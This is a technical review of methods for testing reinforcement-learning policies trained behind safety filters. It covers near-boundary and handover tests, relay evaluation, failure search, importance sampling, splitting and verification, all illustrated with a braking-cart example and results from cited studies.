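The filter's log is another source of starting states. If the training software saves the full state at each intervention, the tester can restart episodes from states the policy steered towards. Not all of these states will be near the boundary, because a cautious filter intervenes early.

The tester can also disturb an ordinary run. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) let a video-game agent play normally, forced it to take 10 or 20 random actions, and then returned control to it. They warn that the episode may end during the random actions, and that the agent may land in a state it already visits in normal play.

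Gadipudi and colleagues edit the states directly. They built a set of states for training and later reused it to examine the trained policies. It has three parts:

- 30% are recorded states from training.
- 30% are recorded states with random noise added, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m for positions and 0.5 m/s for velocities.
- 40% are synthetic states that place robots within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or one another and heading towards it, at a random speed up to 2 m/s.

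Editing a state directly can easily make it irrecoverable. The same noise, applied to a cart at 1.5 m and 2 m/s, would do this about a fifth of the time.

Finally, a person, an older version of the policy or a separately trained policy can run the machine for a while before the policy under test takes over.

### The handover test

A filter-on run can also identify the exact states in which the bare policy would first get into trouble. The procedure is:

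1. Start from a nominal state with the filter on.
2. Continue until the filter first changes a proposed action, and save the full state and the rejected proposal.
3. Execute the rejected proposal and leave the filter off for the rest of the episode.
4. Record whether a violation follows.

This test is derived from the coupling argument, and no published study seems to have used it. It relies on the fact that the filtered and unfiltered paths coincide as long as the policy's proposals satisfy the filter's constraints, which Gadipudi and colleagues prove for robots that set their velocity directly. Carr and colleagues probably ran the closest published experiment, but they removed the shield after a fixed phase of training and let the agents continue to learn.

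Because the paths are identical up to the handover, the saved states occur as often as they would in filter-off runs from the same starts. This isn't true of states from later interventions, because the filter has already changed the path. For example, by 1.1 m the cautious barrier filter has slowed a coasting cart enough to give it a margin of 0.61 m, compared with 0.10 m without the filter. Restarting from every logged intervention would therefore mostly test states that the filter had already made safer.

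If the filter prevents every violation, the violation rate with the filter off is the share of episodes that reach a handover times the share of handovers that end in a violation. As with the near-boundary set N, the tester can collect the handover states with the filter on, then simulate the dangerous part many times from each state with different disturbances.

If a policy samples its actions, restoring only the state can understate the failure rate. Suppose that at 1.15 m and 2 m/s the policy proposes coasting 10% of the time and hard braking otherwise. The filter triggers a handover only when the policy proposes coasting, so without the filter the cart would coast on that step and hit the wall every time. If the tester restores the state but lets the policy draw a new action, the cart brakes in nine cases out of ten, and the measured failure rate falls from 100% to 10%.

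The handover test still covers only the starting states and disturbances that occur in the filter-on runs. To find out what happens after a push, the tester has to push the cart during those runs.

### Removing hopeless starts

If a tester draws speeds between 0 and 2 m/s and distances between 0 and 1 m at random, a third of the starts are irrecoverable, so even a perfect policy would have a violation rate of 33%. The synthetic states of Gadipudi and colleagues also include irrecoverable ones. The robots that control their acceleration can brake at 6 m/s² along each axis, so one driving straight at a wall at 2 m/s needs about 0.33 m to stop and cannot avoid a collision if it starts 0.2 m away.

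One way to screen the starting states is to run a backup policy from each one in the test environment. If the backup avoids a violation, the state was viable and stays in the set. The safe reset that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used in training could also screen the states.

When the backup fails, the state may be irrecoverable or the backup may be too weak. For example, a cart that starts 1.5 m from a wall at 2 m/s will hit it if the backup brakes at 1 m/s², although full braking would stop the cart with half a metre to spare. Starts where the backup fails belong in an undecided group until a stronger controller saves the cart or a calculation shows that no controller could. The tester can report results for that group separately.

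Screening also needs a time limit and, where the environment is random, an allowed probability of failure. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, call a state viable if some policy can keep the system safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. They use a finite T because unbounded noise rules out a guarantee for all time. If T is too short, the check accepts irrecoverable starts. A half-second check would accept the one at 0.9 m and 2 m/s, because the braking cart takes about 0.7 seconds to hit the wall.

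### Two cart policies

If the policy violates the constraint from a start where the backup did not, better control would have prevented the violation.

The next table compares two invented policies with a full-braking backup. The *gentle* policy brakes at 1 m/s² and never harder. The *late* policy coasts for 0.1 seconds after taking control and then brakes fully. On ordinary approaches, both policies brake early enough to stop. Each test start has a random speed up to 2 m/s and a random margin within its band. The percentages are expected violation rates.

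| Safety margin *h* | Full-braking backup | Gentle policy | Late policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 m | 0% | 79% | 75% |
| 0.1–0.3 m | 0% | 56% | 13% |
| 0.3–0.6 m | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.6–1.0 m | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Over 1.0 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the lowest margin band, the two policies have similarly high violation rates, and 100 starts per band are too few to distinguish them. Their violation rates differ more at larger margins. The late policy needs only a slightly earlier reaction or a filter that covers the last 0.2 m. The gentle policy has never learned to brake hard, and at high speed it fails up to a metre from the edge of the viable set. Plotting the violation rate against the margin shows this difference, which a single violation rate measured near the boundary would hide.

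The controller that screens the starts should be stronger than the backup in the training filter, or at least different from it. Suppose the gentle policy trained behind the weak backup, which also brakes at 1 m/s², and the tester uses that same backup to screen the starts. The backup then fails from exactly the starts at which the policy fails. If the tester discards those starts as hopeless, the policy's measured violation rate is 0% in every band.

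### Relay evaluation

The largest published test of this general kind uses unfamiliar states rather than states near the boundary. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023), one trained agent controls a simulated robot until another takes over partway through. The paper calls the first agent a stranger because the two were trained independently.

The robots were a humanoid, a planar two-legged walker (Walker2d), a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". For each robot, Lan and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, for 160 agents in total. The algorithms were SAC, TD3 (another off-policy method), PPO, and a version of PPO designed to tolerate small errors in what the agent observes. Each agent served both as the stranger and as the agent under test.

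Each stranger produced 200 runs of up to 1,000 steps. The researchers kept the 100 runs with the highest returns and sampled five states from each, all with at least 500 steps left. The new agent failed if the simulator ended the run within those 500 steps, normally because the robot had fallen over. The table gives average failure rates.

| Robot | PPO, own states | PPO, other PPO agents' states | SAC, own states | SAC, other SAC agents' states | Range over all pairs of algorithms |
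|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% | 34–96% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% | 15–89% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% | 20–70% |
| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 2–10% |

Lan and colleagues describe the 3.9% for Humanoid as the failure rate in regular testing, but their results table defines it more narrowly, as how often the strangers fail when they continue from the sampled states. Other agents trained with the same algorithm fail from those states four times out of five. The narrower definition makes the comparison stronger because it is like running the backup from the same starting states.

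Results vary widely between agents, however. The standard deviation is 19 percentage points for the 81.6% figure and 34 points for SAC's 38.0%, so some SAC agents did well from other agents' states and some did very badly.

Most failures came soon after the takeover. When SAC agents took over the humanoid from other SAC agents, 21% failed within 50 steps, 31% within 100 and 38% within 500. The simulator's strict definition of a fall explains only some of these failures. When Lan and colleagues let fallen robots continue and counted a failure only if the return stayed below 500 (about 2,800 is normal), the rate was still 31%.

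Snapshots of the humanoid suggest a cause. Each agent balances by holding its upper body in its own fixed posture, and a new agent has to change that posture without falling. A plot of the states that six humanoid agents visited shows almost no overlap between agents, even those trained with the same algorithm.

Ant agents also visited different states from one another, but few of them fell. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the Ant's four legs. Failure rates rose, by a factor of three or four for PPO and SAC, but stayed low. So an unfamiliar state is dangerous only when a few poor actions there are enough to leave the system unable to recover.

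Humanoid agents trained to handle small observation errors still failed from 77% of the states taken from similar agents. Adding a little noise to a policy's inputs therefore does not replace a relay test.

Relay tests can miss states near the boundary because their starting states come from successful runs. If every stranger brakes early, no test will start with the cart at 1.05 m and 2 m/s. A tester who wants near-boundary states needs some strangers that drive fast and brake late. Lan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they drew strangers from SAC agents with randomly varied training settings. The failure rate of the standard SAC agents on the humanoid fell from 38.0% to 16.6%, possibly because some of the new strangers ran more slowly and were easier to take over from.

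The agents' own value estimates gave some warning. On the humanoid, the critics of SAC agents rated their own states at about 590 on average. They rated other SAC agents' states at 305 when the takeover succeeded and 103 when it failed. On the hopper the differences were small. A critic that trained behind a filter might give less warning, because it may rate unsafe proposals too highly. (Lan and colleagues also reduced the failures with a training method, Self-Trajectory Augmentation.)

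### Off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues divide states into three groups. *On-policy* states are those the agent meets when it follows its own policy from the usual starting states. *Off-policy* states are those some other policy could reach from the same starting states. *Unreachable* states are valid, but no policy can reach them from those starting states.

They ran their test on a copy of Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player scores by walking along each line segment for the first time, and the game ends when an enemy touches the player. They trained deep Q-networks, which learn a value for each action from the screen image.

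They produced off-policy states by forcing random actions, having the agent take over from other trained agents, and restarting from games that four people had played. They produced unreachable states by editing the game to remove enemies, move one enemy along its path, add a line segment, mark up to four segments as filled, or put the player somewhere new.

Small edits could sharply reduce an agent's score. In one example, filling in a single segment cut the score by about a factor of ten, even though it brought the player closer to finishing the level. The agents did worst with filled segments and new player positions, where they mostly stood still. They overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states throughout. The best remedy Witty and colleagues found was to vary the training by beginning each game with 50 random actions, which almost doubled the reward from human starts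 and in all the edited games.

To check whether the edited games were simply harder, the researchers also trained separate agents on each kind of edit. Agents trained with filled segments reached 77% of the baseline score, and those trained with new player positions reached 90%, so the ordinary agents' failures on these two edits were avoidable. Agents trained with enemies missing reached only 14%, so a low score on that edit is much weaker evidence that an agent generalises poorly.

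Editing also lets a tester change one thing at a time. With the cart, the tester could hold the distance at 1.5 m and vary only the speed. A state from someone else's game differs from the agent's own states in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a failure.

Neither study used a safety filter, and Witty and colleagues measured scores rather than violations. The agents in both studies had also fallen or lost games during training. A policy trained behind a filter lacks that experience and might do worse, but these experiments didn't test that.

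### A partial test with filters

Gadipudi and colleagues come closest to testing filter-trained policies near the boundary. They evaluated 75 policies on the mixture of recorded, disturbed and synthetic states. For each state, they calculated how far the proposed action fell short of the training filter's constraints.

For robots that control their acceleration, the typical shortfall was 9.1 m/s² after training with SAC and 4.4 m/s² with IQL. Policies with extra training on near-collision states had shortfalls of about 1.2 m/s². Among 21 policies for robots that set their velocity directly, those with larger shortfalls tended to collide more often, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The test takes little compute because it needs one action per state and no simulated driving.

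The test states included approaches that no permitted acceleration could stop, which distorted the results. Because of these states, the shortfall of every acceleration policy with the extra training stayed between 1.15 and 1.25 m/s², however well the policy had learned. Removing those states might have revealed differences between the policies.

A single action also doesn't show whether a robot recovers. Gadipudi and colleagues ran the policies without the filter, but from ordinary starting states. No one seems to have published a count of violations for policies that were trained with a filter and then run without it from screened states near the boundary.

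### Objections to artificial starts

Whether a policy must handle states it would never reach by itself depends on what it has to do. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) calls a policy safe only if it is safe from every viable state. Most machines don't need to meet that standard. For example, a cart whose motor cannot exceed 2 m/s doesn't have to handle 3 m/s on level ground. But a push or another driver may still put the machine in a state that the policy avoids.

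It helps to report results from reachable and unreachable starting states separately. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) did this with agents that had to find a goal in a small four-room world. One set of test starts changed only the agent's position and direction, so the agent could have reached those states during training. The other set also changed the layout of the rooms, which made its states unreachable. Agents that explored for longer during training did better on both sets, although their scores from the training starts hardly changed. The scores from the training starts therefore did not measure how much of the reachable space an agent could handle.

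Edited states can also combine positions and velocities that never occur together. For example, a humanoid given random joint speeds may have a combination of posture and motion that no push or stumble would produce. Screening doesn't remove these states, because an implausible state can still be survivable. It is safer to apply a force for a few steps and simulate the resulting motion, or to use states from recorded runs.

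If a policy uses past observations or actions, a test must supply a history that matches the starting state. Witty and colleagues' agents received the current screen and the previous three, and Gadipudi and colleagues' robots received their own previous action. Suppose a cart policy calculates its speed from two distance readings taken 0.1 seconds apart. If a test starts at 1.05 m and 2 m/s, the earlier reading should be 1.25 m. If the tester enters 1.05 m for both readings, the policy will calculate a speed of zero, and the resulting crash will be due to an error in the test setup.

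The handover test avoids this if the tester continues the same run or saves the policy's memory along with the state. In a relay test, the new policy can receive sensor readings for a while before it takes control. If the policy will start with an empty memory in service, for example because it switches on at the moment of handover, the tester should leave the memory empty.

Readers can also mistake these results for failure rates in normal use. The 81.6% for Humanoid is the chance of failure after a takeover from a stranger. The gentle cart policy hits the wall from 79% of the starts in the lowest band, but if the cart enters that band in one episode out of 1,000, this adds only about 0.08 percentage points to its overall violation rate. The 79% also depends on the tester's choice of speeds. If every start in that band were at 2 m/s, the policy would hit the wall every time.

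## Searching for the start states that cause failure

Random draws from a near-boundary band are enough for the cart, whose state is two numbers. A walking robot's state has dozens, and the starts from which it fails may fill only a small part of the band. A search uses the result of each run to choose the next start.

The policy stays fixed and the filter stays off, so the start is the only thing the tester changes. Let V be the set of viable starts, and let m(s) be the smallest safety margin during a filter-off run from start *s*. The search tries to solve

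minimise m(s) over all s in V.

Control engineers call this kind of problem *falsification*. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines it as finding an initial condition and a series of inputs for which a system breaks its specification. A score called robustness measures how far a run stays from a violation, and a run with a negative score is a counterexample. If the environment is random, m(s) varies between runs from the same start, so the tester can instead minimise its average or look for the start with the highest failure rate.

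If the search were not restricted to V, it would soon converge on irrecoverable starts. Even within V, it favours starts with almost no margin, because m(s) can never exceed the margin at the start. Requiring a starting margin of at least, say, 0.1 m leaves a competent policy time to react.

### A search on the cart

The simplest search is hill climbing. Each round has four steps:

1. Propose a start by slightly changing the best one so far, and redraw it if its margin is below the limit.
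2. Simulate the policy from there with the filter off.
3. Record the smallest margin *h* during the run.
4. Keep the new start if its score is lower than the best so far.

The table follows one such search on the gentle policy, which brakes at 1 m/s² and never harder.

| Run | Start | Smallest margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 m, 1.0 m/s | 2.50 m | First start |
| 2 | 2.4 m, 1.2 m/s | 1.68 m | Keep |
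| 3 | 2.6 m, 1.1 m/s | 2.00 m | Discard |
| 4 | 1.7 m, 1.6 m/s | 0.42 m | Keep |
| 5 | 1.4 m, 1.8 m/s | −0.11 m | Collision |

In the fifth run, the cart hits the wall at about 0.66 m/s. Full braking from the same start would have stopped it 0.59 m before the wall, so the policy caused the collision.

The search needs a graded score. If the score recorded only whether the cart crashed, the first four runs would tie and the tester would have no reason to prefer any of them. But a graded score can also lead the search away from a failure. Suppose the policy has a second fault that makes the network behave as if there were no wall when the cart starts in a small patch of slow, distant states. Scores improve as starts get faster and closer to the wall, so hill climbing moves away from the patch. Restarting the search from many random points helps only if one of them lands in the patch or close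 enough to it for the fault to affect the score.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Much of the later work on testing learned policies builds on *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018). They had only a record of whether each run failed, not a graded score, and they searched only among start states that the task itself could produce.

In their first task, an agent drove a simulated car. A "start" was the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall was a failure. In the second, a simulated humanoid had to stay standing from a given pose, and it failed if its head dropped below 0.7 m. To make sure the poses were survivable, the researchers took them from successful runs of a separately trained agent.

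Their method uses a *failure predictor*, a network f(x) that estimates the probability that the agent will fail from start state x. If the predictor were perfect, the fastest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the start with the highest f(x). Because the predictor is imperfect, they instead drew a batch of random starts (1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid), ran the agent only from the one with the highest f(x), and repeated this with a new batch until the agent failed.

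Training the predictor requires examples of failure, but good agents rarely fail. After roughly 275,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on the logs of earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. The predictor also received the stage of training and the amount of exploration noise as inputs.

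They use a simple case to explain why this can work. Suppose the failure probability is g(x) × k, where g(x) measures how hard the start state x is and k measures how unreliable the agent is. Weaker agents provide many more examples of failure from which to learn g. An error in k doesn't affect the search, because it changes every prediction by the same factor and preserves their order.

The table gives the number of episodes each approach needed. The first two rows are medians over five agents.

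| Goal and method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find one failure, predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate the failure rate, predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

For the last two rows, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The median saving in the search for a failure was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The savings in computing time were smaller, 27-fold and 61-fold, because the predictor takes time to train.

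Random testing could easily have missed the humanoid's failures. Even 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent's whole training, would have about a 6.5% chance of containing no fall. When 50 versions of the agent were compared, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank them. The predictor led to a version more than three times as reliable. Reliability also rose and fell during training, so the last version was not a safe choice.

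The predictor learns from failures in the training log, but if the policy was trained behind a filter that worked, the log contains none. Uesato and colleagues did not have this problem. To collect failures, the tester could save copies of the policy during training and run the early ones in a simulator with the filter off. Counting the filter's interventions as failures takes less work, but a cautious filter would cause many safe starts to be mislabeled.

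The approach also assumes that weak and strong versions of the policy fail from related start states. If the final policy has a new fault that no earlier version had, the predictor has no examples of it.

### Later searches

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, also use a predictor trained on the agent's log. But their tool, Indago, alters a start state step by step to raise its predicted chance of failure, instead of picking the worst of a random batch. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) adds a second objective that favours varied starts, so the search finds more than one kind of failure.

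These predictors estimate a pass or a fail directly from the start state. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model on step-by-step records of the agent's actions and the environment's responses during training. The model predicts how an episode would unfold from a proposed start, and only the starts with the worst predictions are run in the real simulator. With 50 simulator runs per test, the best versions of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in a parking task, 21.5 with a humanoid and 12.2 in driving from camera images, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best competing predictors. The humanoid difference could be due to chance. Random testing found at most four on any task.

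Xu and colleagues also corrected two errors in how earlier studies counted failures. First, training logs contain failures that the agent later learned to avoid. When the researchers reran the parking starts with the final agent, more than half of the recorded failures no longer occurred. Second, a search that begins from known failures can return those same failures. In one driving test, an average of 36.8 of the 50 runs failed, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of failures already in the log.

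Guided search does not always beat random testing by much. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) gave five search programs and a random tester 12 hours each on three tasks. They counted a crash only if a separately trained, more reliable policy completed the task from the same start. On a two-legged walker, the best program, MDPFuzz, found 11,945 distinct crashes. Random testing came second with 8,026, ahead of the other four programs. In the most complex task, simulated city driving, three of the five programs found more crashes than random testing, but their results varied widely between repetitions.

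The agents in this comparison failed from between 1.1% and 7.2% of random starts, which explains most of the contrast with the 3,100-fold saving. When one start in 60 causes a crash, running many simulations quickly is more useful than choosing each one carefully. The random tester completed about 445,000 runs on the walker, while one of the elaborate programs completed about 7,400. Random testing is also enough for a filter-trained policy that fails in most runs without the filter. A careful search becomes worthwhile when the remaining violations are rare or each run is expensive, as on a real robot.

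### Turning a search into a violation rate

A collision found by a search shows that the policy can fail from that start, at least in that simulator, but it doesn't measure how often the policy fails in use. The humanoid search took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall in agents that typically fell once in 110,000.

*Importance sampling* recovers the frequency by giving each run a weight. Let p(s) be the probability of a start under the nominal distribution and q(s) its probability in the test. After n test runs, the estimate is

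violation rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of p(s)/q(s) over the runs that failed.

Suppose 1% of a cart's nominal starts are close to the wall, and the policy hits the wall from 60% of these and from no others. The policy's violation rate is then 0.6%. The tester draws close starts half the time, which is fifty times their nominal frequency, so each gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. In 100 runs, about 50 start close to the wall and about 30 of those end in a collision. The estimate is 30 × 0.02/100 = 0.6%, with a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points. Plain random testing would need about 7,100 runs to be as precise.

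Uesato and colleagues used their predictor to build the test distribution. When outcomes are partly random, the most precise estimate comes from drawing each start in proportion to its nominal probability times the square root of its failure probability. A start that fails 1% of the time is then drawn one-tenth as often as an equally common start that always fails. Without the square root, it would be drawn one-hundredth as often.

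He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used weighted tests for a simulated four-legged robot whose original policy failed in only about 3.6 of every 10,000 random runs. They also ran 50 trials on a real robot, but the uneven weights reduced the effective sample size to only 12.4, so the trials were roughly as informative as 12 equally weighted ones.

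### Splitting rare failures into common steps

Importance sampling needs a test distribution that suits the policy. *Multilevel splitting*, which Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, trace to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951, needs only a graded score. It breaks the path to a failure into stages and multiplies their probabilities:

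P(violation) = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2 after level 1) × … × P(violation after the last level).

For example, the cart policy enters the near-boundary set N, where the margin is below 0.3 m, in 1% of nominal episodes and then hits the wall 60% of the time. The tester adds an intermediate level at a margin of 0.6 m.

1. Of 1,000 nominal runs, 100 fall below a margin of 0.6 m. The tester discards the other 900.
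2. The tester restarts 1,000 copies from the points where those 100 runs crossed the level, with new random disturbances. Of these, 100 fall below 0.3 m.
3. The tester restarts another 1,000 copies from those crossings, and 600 hit the wall.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.6%. The earlier test, which restarts episodes from recorded entries into N, is the same method with a single level.

At a failure rate of 0.6%, cloning needs only modestly fewer runs than random testing, but the difference grows as failures become rarer. With six levels that each pass one run in ten, 6,000 runs can measure a rate of one in a million with a standard error of about 23% of that rate, under ideal conditions. Random testing would need about 18 million runs for the same precision. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies this cloning to simulated self-driving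 cars. Cloning works only if something random happens after the restart, since otherwise every copy repeats the original run. In a deterministic simulator, the tester has to vary the starts instead.

### When the test misses a kind of failure

Suppose the importance-sampling example also includes the patch of slow, distant starts that hill climbing missed. If the patch contains 0.5% of nominal starts and the policy fails from all of them, the true violation rate is 1.1%. But if the test never draws from the patch, the estimate stays at 0.6%, and more runs shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate.

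Sampling the patch with a tiny probability removes the bias in theory but helps little in practice. If one test start in 1,000 comes from the patch, each such start has a weight of 5. With 100 runs per test, about nine tests in ten miss the patch and give an estimate of roughly 0.6%. Most of the others give about 5.6%. The average over many such tests is the correct 1.1%, but hardly any single test comes close to it.

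Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) measured this error in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. They tested a pendulum that random pushes could tip over to the left or the right, which happened about twice in 100,000 runs. They weighted the pushes instead of the starts, but the arithmetic is the same. The cross-entropy method, a standard technique, repeatedly refits the test distribution to the most dangerous runs so far. It ended up pushing the pendulum in only one direction, and its estimates were 54% too low on average.

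The spread between ten repetitions was only about five percentage points, so a tester who repeated the test would have been reassured by how closely the results agreed. The researchers' own method, which let the pushes depend on the pendulum's current state, found both directions, and its estimate was about 4% too low.

One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the starts from the nominal distribution. With a share of one half, no weight can exceed 2, and a 2,000-run test should include at least five starts from the patch. Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside the guided one and using the random test's estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the number of runs. He and colleagues mix in a share of their original scenarios for the same reason. They also use a single risk model to choose training scenarios, to decide which of two policies should act,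 and to choose test scenarios. A failure this model does not predict is likely to be rare in both the training data and the test.

Splitting can miss a kind of failure too. If one nominal run in 5,000 heads towards a second type of collision, there is an 82% chance that none of the first 1,000 runs will do so. Copies of those runs may never reach that type of collision. According to *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), too few samples at any level can make the final estimate badly wrong.

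### When the search finds nothing

Uesato and colleagues also tried a search that reran every start from which the humanoid had fallen in training. It found no failures for one of the five agents, which had learned to cope with those poses but still fell from others. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, each program missed most of the crash-causing starts that the others found.

An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the tester can show that the search covered the possible starts. Random sampling gives limited coverage, because the 95% bound for clean nominal tests also holds for independent draws from any other set of starts. The bound does not hold for hill climbing, because its runs cluster where the score directs them.

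In a deterministic simulator, testing a grid of starts can also rule out violations at untested starts. For the cart, starts up to 5 m and 2 m/s form a grid of about 25,000 points at a spacing of 2 cm and 0.02 m/s. If the tester can prove that moving a start to the nearest grid point never changes the smallest margin by more than 5 cm, and every tested viable start keeps a margin of more than 5 cm, there are no violations between the points either. Such a proof is difficult for a neural network because a small change in the input can switch it from braking to coasting. The number of points also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so ten variables with 100 values each would require 10²⁰ runs.

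Formal verification uses calculation to check whole regions of states instead of running the policy from individual starts. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish two versions. A *step-wise* check determines whether the policy could choose an unsafe action anywhere in a region. For the cart, it could prove that the policy brakes at 1.9 m/s² or more in every state in a small box near the boundary. A *multi-step* check covers all the trajectories from a set of starts, as a claim about collisions requires. Exact methods can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Faster methods calculate a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state, but it also includes some unreachable ones, and this excess tends to grow with each step.

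Multi-step proofs can fail early even for policies that do very well in ordinary tests. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) could verify one cart-and-pole policy with a near-perfect score for only 27 of 200 steps. Such a result gives the tester a small region of states to simulate next. It does not prove that the policy fails at step 28, because the possible violation may lie in a part of the calculated set that the system cannot reach.

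## Training on the missing states

Once a search has found starting states from which a policy fails, the designer can train the policy from those states. This also tests whether a filter-trained policy fails because its training left out certain states. If so, training in those states should prevent many of the failures, and the same amount of extra training elsewhere should prevent fewer.

Such practice can help for two reasons, however. Restarting the cart near the wall with the filter off supplies missing states, but it also supplies missing consequences, because the cart now hits the wall when the policy coasts. To separate the two, a designer could fine-tune four copies of one policy for the same number of steps:

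| | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary starts** | Extra training only | Adds consequences |
| **Near-boundary starts** | Adds states | Adds both |

The separation would be imperfect because an unfiltered policy also drifts into new states from ordinary starting states. No published study seems to have compared all four.

Keeping the filter on near the boundary can also be impractical. If the gentle cart policy starts an episode at 1.2 m and 2 m/s with its original filter on, the weak backup takes over and the cart hits the wall anyway. The states missing from training are the ones this filter cannot handle, so practising in them requires a stronger filter or no filter.

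### Copying the filter at near-collision states

Gadipudi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on filter-trained policies, from their work with robot teams. Their IQL policies, which learn only from executed actions, still collided in 8.0% of episodes without the filter. The researchers then added training on their mixture of recorded, disturbed and synthetic near-collision states. For each state, a simple controller proposes an action toward the goal, the training filter corrects it, and the policy learns to copy the corrected action. The robots never have to visit these states, because the filter can compute a correction using only a description of the state.

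In the same task, with three robots and four obstacles, the full method had no collisions in 300 filter-off episodes, and 93.4% of the robots reached their goals. Policies trained with the method of Yang and colleagues, which rewards safe proposals but adds no states, collided in 44.0% of episodes, and only 11.4% of the robots reached their goals. The full method's 300 episodes were split evenly among three policies, so each policy could still have a true collision rate of up to 3%.

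This is good evidence that the missing states mattered, but the method also gives the policy the right action at each one and penalises actions that break the filter's constraints. The added states were also not always enough. When the robots observed the whole scene instead of only what was near them, the collision rate in this task was 8.3%.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove how far a policy's errors can carry a robot that sets its velocity directly. Let *h* be the barrier value, α the rate at which the filter lets *h* shrink, and ν the amount by which the policy exceeds the filter's limit at a given step. With time steps of length Δt,

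h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) h(now) − Δt ν.

The factor (1 − αΔt) shrinks the effect of earlier errors at every step, so errors do not build up as they can in imitation learning. If ν never exceeds ν_max, *h* never falls below −ν_max/α. For example, if α is 2 per second and errors are at most 0.1 m/s, a robot can intrude at most 5 cm into the safety margin around an obstacle.

A low training loss limits ν only on the training mixture. To extend the result to the states the robots meet in use, the researchers assume that no region of states is more than C times as likely in use as in the mixture. Their bound on the collision probability at each step is proportional to C. Like nominal tests, the bound gives no guarantee in regions that the mixture never includes, but the designer chooses the mixture and can widen it, unlike a fixed set of recorded runs.

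### Restarting from old states

Lan and colleagues tried to reduce the failures they had found with relay evaluation, in which one agent takes over from another that was trained independently. They trained additional SAC agents, then started most of the learner's episodes from states those agents had visited. The table gives the learner's failure rate when it took over from other SAC agents that had supplied none of the training states.

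| Robot | No added states | 1 agent's states | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% | 55.7% | 41.5% | 24.0% | 11.4% | 13.2% |
| Walker2d | 26.9% | 28.6% | 20.0% | 9.0% | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| Hopper | 32.6% | 19.8% | 10.2% | 8.6% | 4.0% | 4.4% |

Failures fell as the starting states became more varied, as one would expect if missing coverage had caused the failures. Training on states from a single agent made the humanoid perform worse, possibly because the learner overfitted to them.

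Training sixteen extra agents is expensive. *Self-Trajectory Augmentation* (STA) uses the learner's own history instead:

1. During training, the algorithm saves states from which the agent went on to earn a reasonable reward over the next 50 steps. This suggests that the robot was still controllable there.
2. About nine episodes in ten begin from a saved state and last at most 100 steps. The rest begin normally.
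3. To pick a start, the algorithm draws five saved states and uses the one that the current critic values least, since the agent is probably least familiar with it.

STA cut failure rates more than threefold in nine of the twelve combinations of robot and stranger algorithm, and by a factor of 2.3 to 3 in the others. When the humanoid took over from other SAC agents, its failure rate fell from 38.0% to 5.8%. With the most difficult strangers, it fell from 83.8% to 25.2%. Average returns from ordinary starts did not fall, and training took the same three million steps.

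Choosing the least familiar state made a large difference. When the state was instead chosen at random from the saved ones, the humanoid failed 19.7% of the time. Storing every training transition without restarting from old states did not work. An agent trained this way failed 34.1% of the time on the humanoid and 41.3% on Walker2d, where ordinary SAC failed 26.9% of the time. A likely reason is that old transitions record what an earlier policy did in a state, while restarting there produces data on what the current policy does.

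Missing coverage is only part of the explanation, though. Lan and colleagues plotted the saved states of one STA agent and found that these left many of the strangers' states uncovered. The agent had therefore improved in states unlike those it had practised in.

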